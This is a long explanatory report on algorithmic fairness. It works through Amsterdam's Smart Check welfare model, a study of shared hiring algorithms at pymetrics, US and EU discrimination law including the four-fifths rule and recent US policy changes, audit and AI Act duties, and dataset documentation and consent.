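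Narayanan would leave some of these questions to democratic politics. In 2016 reporters found that white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. No formula can determine how much a retailer owes its customers for past segregation, and Narayanan expects the public to resist any answer it hasn't accepted. That is a reasonable prediction about which answers will last, but public acceptance is a weaker guide to what is fair, since anti-discrimination laws exist partly to protect people whom a majority is willing to treat badly.

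### The limits of looking for discrimination

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that fairness research has inherited three weaknesses from American discrimination law. First, lawyers look for a culprit, and researchers similarly look for bad data or a bad algorithm, which leaves out wider social causes. Second, courts have tended to consider one attribute at a time. They compared Black women's claims with the treatment of Black men or white women, and so missed discrimination specific to Black women. Hoffmann adds that both lawyers and researchers ask who is disadvantaged but seldom how others came to be advantaged. Third, both concentrate on rights, opportunities and wealth, which makes it hard to account for insults to dignity, such as the search results that Noble documented.

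Hoffmann's most concrete example concerns equal error rates. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 people in a richer group and 200 in a poorer group of the same size. If 80% of the richer people and 30% of the poorer ones have the time and money for a successful appeal, 40 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 140 in the second. The model satisfies the criterion, but the agency's final decisions wrongly refuse far more people in the poorer group.

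This is a good reason to measure errors both before and after appeals, which an agency could do with ordinary records. The objection about social causes is harder to act on because Hoffmann offers no method for deciding which parts of a social hierarchy a particular lender or employer should be held responsible for. Hoffmann presents the three limits as a starting point for further work.

There is still a good case for testing models. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with leading Amazon to scrap a résumé screener biased by gender, Facebook to change how it targets advertisements, and a British police force to change a risk tool over concerns that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan also stands by the textbook's position that unequal error rates are a meaningful diagnostic, though organisations should never treat equal error rates as a constraint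 to satisfy.

The Kentucky research suggests a further defence of measurement. Researchers had to separate the tool's contribution from the judges' to find that the disparity came from how judges in different counties responded. Addressing several of Narayanan's complaints would also require more measurement. Checking validity means comparing scores with job performance, and checking appeals means counting the errors they correct in each group. It is therefore a "category error" to claim that a model is fair, but not to measure its error rates.

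### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate is a useful case because the city took such care over it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a five-year project that cost hundreds of thousands of euros and involved consultants, academics and repeated tests for bias. The system used an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each of the 15 features affected a score. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

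According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the training data came from 3,400 past investigations, in which suspicious cases were heavily overrepresented. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) attributes many biases to models that use sensitive information such as age or gender. In May 2022, the month the handbook was published, the city's analysts tested Smart Check, which used neither, and found that it was biased anyway. The table gives results for the first model. The first and third rows are calculated from the other figures, which Lighthouse Reports published.

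| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled worth investigating | 60% | 47% |
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| True positive rate | 59% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Among applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that equalising the false discovery rate would put too much weight on efficiency.

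Two groups can be equal on this measure and still have different false positive rates. If staff consider more of one group's applications worth investigating, fewer people in that group can be wrongly flagged, so the same share of the whole group is a larger share of those people. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the false positive rates would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

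To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 500 Western applicants, 200 of them worth investigating, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them worth investigating. Counting each of the 200 as 1.25 cases and each of the 300 as 0.83 makes both totals about 250. The opposite weights on the remaining cases keep each group's total at about 500, so the model is no longer trained to treat one group as more suspect. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, which removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants.

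However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems show that several gaps can't all be zero when base rates differ, but they don't rule out shrinking all of them. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to conclude that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The next table applies two hypothetical changes to the first model's figures, keeping the number of correct flags the same.

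| Gap between the two groups, in percentage points | First model | 15% of each group wrongly flagged | A third fewer wrong flags in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The middle column shows the trade-off Amsterdam faced. In the last column every gap narrows because the model has become more accurate for both groups. Reweighting could not reliably do that, since it gives the model no new information about anyone. The worse result for parents was a side effect that no theorem made inevitable, and the city could have checked for it.

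In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first model had been biased against men. The pilot also led to the extra investigations described earlier. The city shelved the pilot in November 2023, though Lighthouse Reports dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among the model's advantages.

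Some of these failures were statistical. The first model's bias was one, and the city found it in testing before it affected anybody. The excess of investigations was probably another, since the threshold seems to have been too low. The reversal was also statistical, and nobody has explained it. It suggests that a correction that works on one set of applications may not last when the applicants change, though three months is a short test and chance may have played a part. The subjective labels were a measurement problem, which tests against similar judgements could not have revealed.

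Other problems had little to do with the model's numbers. The pilot's design was flawed because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. That comparison mattered because the city had earlier taken the unusual step of testing its caseworkers for bias, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without it, the pilot's results look like a new injustice, even though they resemble the caseworkers' bias.

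The strongest objection came from the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates. After hearing the council's views, the city cut the number of features and dropped age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understates what it might find. But the council mainly objected to subjecting everyone to suspicion in a system where investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes, and a perfectly unbiased model would not have resolved that objection.

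The official who managed the pilot thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. Surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain suggest that the council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that respondents chose between waiting longer for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI system. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Mentioning a right of appeal raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical, and distrust doesn't prove that a system is unfair, but officials who have never claimed benefits may misjudge what claimants will accept.

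### Rejected by every employer

Some unfairness arises across institutions. Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants from every group. If they judge independently, about 1% of the people who apply to all five will be rejected by all five (0.4⁵). If they all use the same model, 40% will, because it rejects the same people each time. An auditor who examines only one employer will find the same selection rates in both cases.

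*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in the records of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models therefore learned who resembled the existing staff, and the researchers had no data on whether those people were good at the job.

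On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every application had independently faced the average chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rate for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

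Two features of the system help explain the pattern. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one company used, although few people applied to two companies with the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with those of an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. They take this as a sign that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics comes from employers sharing one vendor. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants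 differ, and many employers would reject a weak candidate even if each judged separately and well. The study has no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it can't show how much of the excess comes from these differences.

The vendor did not shut anyone out completely, either. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and of the 939 people with results, even the least successful was recommended by 52 models. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to jobs like those each person had actually sought, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

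*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm shared hiring algorithms do overall. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will remain jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm changes who the ten are, and a variety of algorithms could also exclude members of one race or sex. This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms create unemployment, but it doesn't answer the worry about individuals. If the same ten people are rejected every time, they face long unemployment, which does far more damage than ten short spells spread among different people.

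The overall hiring figures also hid differences between races. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 80% test. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* shows how such an average can mislead with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants for finance jobs. If applicants of each race are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the overall rate is 55% for both races, but the ratio in finance is 0.6.

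When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance. About 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions. These figures cover only people who stated their race, about 40% of the total. Pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model before release, and a study it funded had confirmed this for seven models. Here too, fairness in development did not guarantee fairness in use. The researchers did not compare these employers' choices with the ones they would have made without the tools, so their study can't support the Stanford HAI summary's description of the tools as increasing racial bias.

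The researchers had to analyze the same records in two ways, separating the positions to find racial disparities and linking each person's applications across employers to find repeated rejection. A single employer can do the first analysis for its own jobs but not the second, because it doesn't know where else its applicants have been turned down.

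## How discrimination law differs from the formal criteria

A table of results either meets a formal fairness criterion or fails it. A court deciding a discrimination case may start from the same table, but it must also decide whom to compare, whether the organisation had a good enough reason for the gap between groups, and whether another method would have done less harm. Whether an employer satisfies or violates demographic parity therefore doesn't determine whether it wins its case.

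### The questions a court asks

Suppose an employer's model selects 50% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women. A woman it rejected could bring two kinds of claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. A woman rejected by a hiring model would have a strong case if the model marked applicants down for being women, or if the employer chose the model's features to keep women out. A claim needs only one victim, so she doesn't need statistics, though they may help prove intent.

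A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

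Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

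EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" without adequate justification.

| | US disparate treatment | US disparate impact | EU direct discrimination | EU indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is compared? | The applicant and someone of another group, real or imagined | Groups of applicants or qualified people | The applicant and someone in a comparable situation, real or imagined | Groups affected by the rule |
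| How large a gap? | None needed | Large enough to rule out chance; some courts also want it to matter in practice | None needed | No fixed figure |
| What justifies it? | Rarely anything; never for race | Job-relatedness and business necessity | Only exceptions written into the law | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
| Does a less harmful alternative matter? | Not usually | Yes, and the applicant must show it | Not usually | Yes, as part of whether the rule is necessary |

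Under EU law, direct discrimination does not require a hostile motive, and accuracy is no defence to it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on sound actuarial data. Insurers in the EU therefore may not use sex to set prices, even if their model is perfectly calibrated.

### What a ratio below four-fifths shows

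The 80% test that the pymetrics models passed overall is known as the four-fifths rule. Four US agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces Title VII, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, so the women's rate is half the rate needed to meet this rule of thumb.

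That would ordinarily give an agency good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, because the second and third steps remain. It may not complete the first step either, since the ratio ignores the number of applicants. The table's last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the employer had selected the same number of people at random.

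| Men and women applying (each) | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.9 | Under 0.01% |

The first employer fails the four-fifths test on very weak evidence, while the third passes despite a gap that chance can't explain. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men instead of women.

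American courts rely mostly on tests of statistical significance. As Raghavan and Kim explain, an applicant can prove disparate impact even when the ratio of selection rates is above four-fifths, and a ratio below four-fifths does not always prove it. Software developers who treat the four-fifths rule as a legal standard are therefore mistaken. The guidelines list exceptions for small numbers and for significant gaps too small to violate the rule.

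Another exception concerns who applies. Suppose an employer hires 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then advertises to women with less experience. Another 100 women apply, and it hires ten of them. The employer has hired more women, but their selection rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, and the ratio of their rate to men's has fallen from 0.89 to 0.56. Conversely, an employer can raise its ratio by discouraging women from applying.

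The ratio also depends on which outcome we count. If a model passes 98% of men and 92% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, yet women fail four times as often as men.

Candidates can also challenge one step of a promotion process when the final results do not disadvantage their group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue over it, because Title VII protects individuals and not only the group as a whole.

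### Why data mining fits American doctrine badly

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that neither kind of American discrimination claim is well suited to models that learn from data. Disparate treatment requires showing that someone meant to discriminate, but most of the problems they describe, such as labels that reflect prejudice or features that describe one group poorly, arise unintentionally. An employer could also use a model to hide deliberate discrimination, which an applicant would find hard to prove.

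A disparate impact claim looks more promising, and the applicant may well get through the first step. The second step is harder for the applicant, because the employer has to show that its practice predicts something relevant to the job, and models are trained to predict. If the label is reasonable and the model predicts it, the employer has most of its defence.

Barocas and Selbst point out that the choice of label matters, since hiring people by how long they will probably stay may exclude more members of some groups than hiring by how productive they will be. But an employer has a legitimate interest in both, and courts rarely tell a business what to value. The third step is little help to a plaintiff whose proposed alternative is to collect better data, because the employer can argue that the expense means it is not equally effective.

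Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, replied that a bare correlation should not be enough to justify a model, and that the employer should also have to show that the data and the model are free of the errors that produce unfair results. This is a sensible reading of "job related", because otherwise an employer could defend using a label distorted by prejudice simply by showing that the model predicts it well.

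The third step may also be stronger than it looked in 2016. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues, including Kim and Barocas, argue that many models usually predict an outcome about equally well, and some exclude fewer members of a disadvantaged group. If so, an equally effective alternative will often exist. Applicants can't easily find it without the employer's data, so the researchers want companies to have the duty to search for one.

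### Why European courts resist a formula

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell studied the case law of the EU Court of Justice and national courts. They found no consistent threshold for an unlawful disparity and no fixed way to choose the groups to compare, because judges decide both case by case.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of British men and 68.9% of women had been in their jobs long enough to claim unfair dismissal. The court thought this gap did not look large enough by itself to indicate discrimination, but said a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for years. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up on pylons in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at eye level elsewhere. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the court let her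 rely on discrimination law. It also gave weight to how offensive and stigmatising the practice was, which a table of error rates would not show.

Wachter and colleagues think a formula can't replace this kind of judgment, and they worry that victims of an algorithm may not notice that it treats them worse. But they propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, to help courts. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

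In the invented Berkeley example, with 100 applicants of each sex, women are 44% of those admitted and 54% of those rejected. Within each department, women make up the same share of both groups. A judge has to decide whether choice of department is a legitimate reason for the overall gap or part of the discrimination, because the statistic can't show which it is.

A developer could object that a standard this flexible can't be stated in advance, so it gives little guidance to the designers of a hiring model, who must decide what gap to accept before any court has seen it. Judges who decide by intuition may also treat similar cases differently, which is itself unfair. These objections support published rules of thumb with exceptions, much like the American rule. They don't show that a developer can automate the verdict, since someone would still have to recognise a case like the Bulgarian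 meters.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, applied discrimination law directly to an algorithm. It found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex, and found that Facebook showed advertisements for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men and for jobs such as preschool teacher mainly to women.

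Sweeney's study of arrest ads left open whether the advertiser or Google's delivery system caused the pattern. In this case, the advertiser did not seek to treat men and women differently, so banning advertisers from targeting by sex would not have prevented the difference. The people affected never applied for the jobs, so there were no selection decisions or job outcomes from which to calculate error rates. The institute's decisions are not legally binding, but they serve as a warning to other platforms.

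### Correcting for race without using race

An American employer that finds a disparity may not be free to remove it in the most direct way. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters an exam for promotion. Of the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that before an employer takes such action because of race, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and that a statistical disparity alone fell well short of that.

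Some methods computer scientists use to equalise error rates would meet the same objection. Lowering the cut-off for women in the invented firm would close the gap, but since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. Employers may still record applicants' sex to measure the gap, and the guidelines require them to keep such records.

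The design of the model falls between these. The court in *Ricci* said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everybody has a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, a firm could drop a feature that screens out women and predicts nothing, since no applicant would yet have a score to lose. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view would make it risky for employers to search for a less discriminatory model, although the third step of a disparate-impact case assumes that they can adopt one.

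EU law allows more room for positive action but limits automatic preferences. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that always promoted the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. A fixed bonus for women inside a scoring model would look more like the first rule than the second.

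### American policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281; JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, and it reads Title VII more narrowly at every step. Under this reading, the applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap. Business necessity requires only that the practice be a reasonable way of serving a valid aim. The applicant must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. According to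 the Justice Department, employers don't break the law by using aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks simply because the results differ between groups.

On this reading, almost any model that predicts something about the job would pass. The opinion treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost without any finding of intent. The opinion responds that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its argument about incentives is stronger. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and *Ricci* shows that an employer that fears a lawsuit may discard a test because of race. But the law does not require employers to eliminate a disparity they can justify.

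Other agencies have acted on the same view:

- The federal personnel office deleted the guidelines from its own hiring rules, as OPM (2026) announced.
- In July the Education Department dropped its rule against school policies with unequal effects, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
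- The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

None of this repeals Title VII. As National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and courts do not have to adopt the department's reading. Rescission would remove the agencies' detailed method for proving that a test is job-related, which also protected employers who followed it. An employer may therefore face less federal enforcement but more uncertainty about how to defend itself.

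### Laws that require an audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to get an independent audit of the tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

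The law uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule but sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require an employer to change a tool with a low ratio. It also doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so an employer could comply fully while using a tool that would fail the second step of a disparate-impact case.

Compliance appears to be low. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. The missing reports don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked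 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The agency had received two complaints in two years, and candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The 2024 version covered "high-risk" systems in areas including jobs, lending, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, and required deployers to assess each system's effects every year. Testing a system for bias and widening a pool of applicants to increase diversity did not count as algorithmic discrimination, which addressed part of the tension in *Ricci*. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow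 time to rewrite it.

### The EU's duties on data

The EU's AI Act regulates how systems are developed, and its requirements apply whether or not anyone complains. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. It turns the preamble's call for "sufficiently representative" data into a legal duty. Training and testing data must also be relevant, suited to the place where the system will operate, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to prevent them.

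The article sets no maximum gap between groups. It refers to prohibited discrimination, so developers still have to consult the case law, in which Wachter and colleagues found no fixed threshold. Representative data do not guarantee a lawful result, because they can accurately record an employer's past prejudice.

Checking for bias against an ethnic or religious group requires knowing who belongs to it, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to use these data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to limit access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once the bias was corrected. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so an audit by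 sex is legally easier than one by ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, has since widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Stand-alone systems include those for employment, education and credit (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU must rely mainly on the older discrimination and privacy laws.

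Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the Commission approves a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a developer who follows it has met the AI Act duties it covers. The presumption would not apply to discrimination law, so a developer could meet the standard and still lose a discrimination case brought by a rejected applicant.

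## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

A law can require an organisation to prevent bias without specifying how. Researchers have proposed changes to the data, the models and the institutions that use them. They know more about how many organisations adopt these remedies than about whether the remedies help anyone.

### Documenting the data

A hospital that downloads a collection of X-rays may not know which patients it leaves out or who labelled the images. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document answering such questions, like the specification sheet for an electronic component. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a datasheet covers, including the dataset's purpose, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses it doesn't suit. *Expanding ML-Documentation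 Standards For Better Security* (2025) gives two more of the original questions, for data about people: whether the dataset identifies groups such as races or genders, and whether the information came from the people themselves.

Limited evidence suggests that datasheets change how people work. In a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The groups were small, and noticing a problem in an experiment is easier than delaying a product because of one.

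The documentation for many datasets leaves out the most important information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, 2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 38 of which were about people.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets that give it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have used the data | 95% |
| How somebody collected the data | 53% |
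| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Whether the people in the data consented | 5% (2 of the 38 about people) |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Some of the missing answers may be in papers about the datasets. Popular datasets also tend to have better documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, had any text in their documentation in March 2023, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. It also found that even the 100 most downloaded datasets devoted just 2.1% of their documentation to social impact, bias and other limitations. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that competition organisers reported patients' sex for 30% of tasks and sufficiently detailed ages for 5%.

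The forms that websites provide seem to affect what dataset creators document. In Rondina and colleagues' sample, every dataset on two of the sites had terms of use, compared with 48% of those on Hugging Face. A site could probably get more information about consent by adding a field for it.

Developers of large models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. The index had added companies and questions, which may explain part of the fall. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five such summaries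 by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement was not due to start until August 2026.

The main objection to documentation is that it describes a dataset without improving it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes this point about the rules of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which encourage datasheets but focus mostly on description. Recording in a complete datasheet that prejudiced assessors wrote the labels would not make the labels any less prejudiced.

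### Asking people for their data

Many image datasets consist of photographs that researchers copied from the web without asking the people in them. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to test software for bias without such photographs. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with about 45% from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania.

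The people pictured in FHIBE signed a form explaining how others would use their images. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) published a datasheet for the dataset.

The researchers used detailed records of each image to look for the causes of gaps in accuracy. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to greater variation in their hairstyles. If they are right, a developer could improve how the software handles varied hairstyles instead of collecting more photographs of this group.

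The records also helped explain why software that finds people in a picture worked better for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. One such model's performance did not differ significantly by skin tone among the FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible.

These methods are expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for the 28,703 images it collected for FHIBE and rejected most of them, so each image it kept cost about $30. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time. At FHIBE's average of $10.75 per image collected, a dataset the size of ImageNet (14 million images) would cost about $150 million.

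Good pay may also have attracted fraud, though the researchers could not confirm this. They removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the person who submitted the image was not the person shown. They then searched the web for a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 (3.5%), which suggests that a few people in the final dataset may not have consented. The people removed were more often older and lighter-skinned, so the checks changed the dataset's demographic mix.

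FHIBE is also too small for some comparisons between groups. It divides people into 1,234 groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. By the formula given earlier, an accuracy of 90% measured on nine independent images has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. FHIBE is for testing, so researchers can use it to find gaps between groups, but they would need millions of other images to train a better model.

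### When inclusion does harm

Efforts to include more people can exploit them. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a collection of nearly a million photographs meant to make face recognition fairer. NBC News reported that the photographs came from the website Flickr and that the people in them had not agreed to this use. The same year, contractors collecting face scans for Google told the New York Daily News that their managers had sent them to find people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offer them $5 gift cards.

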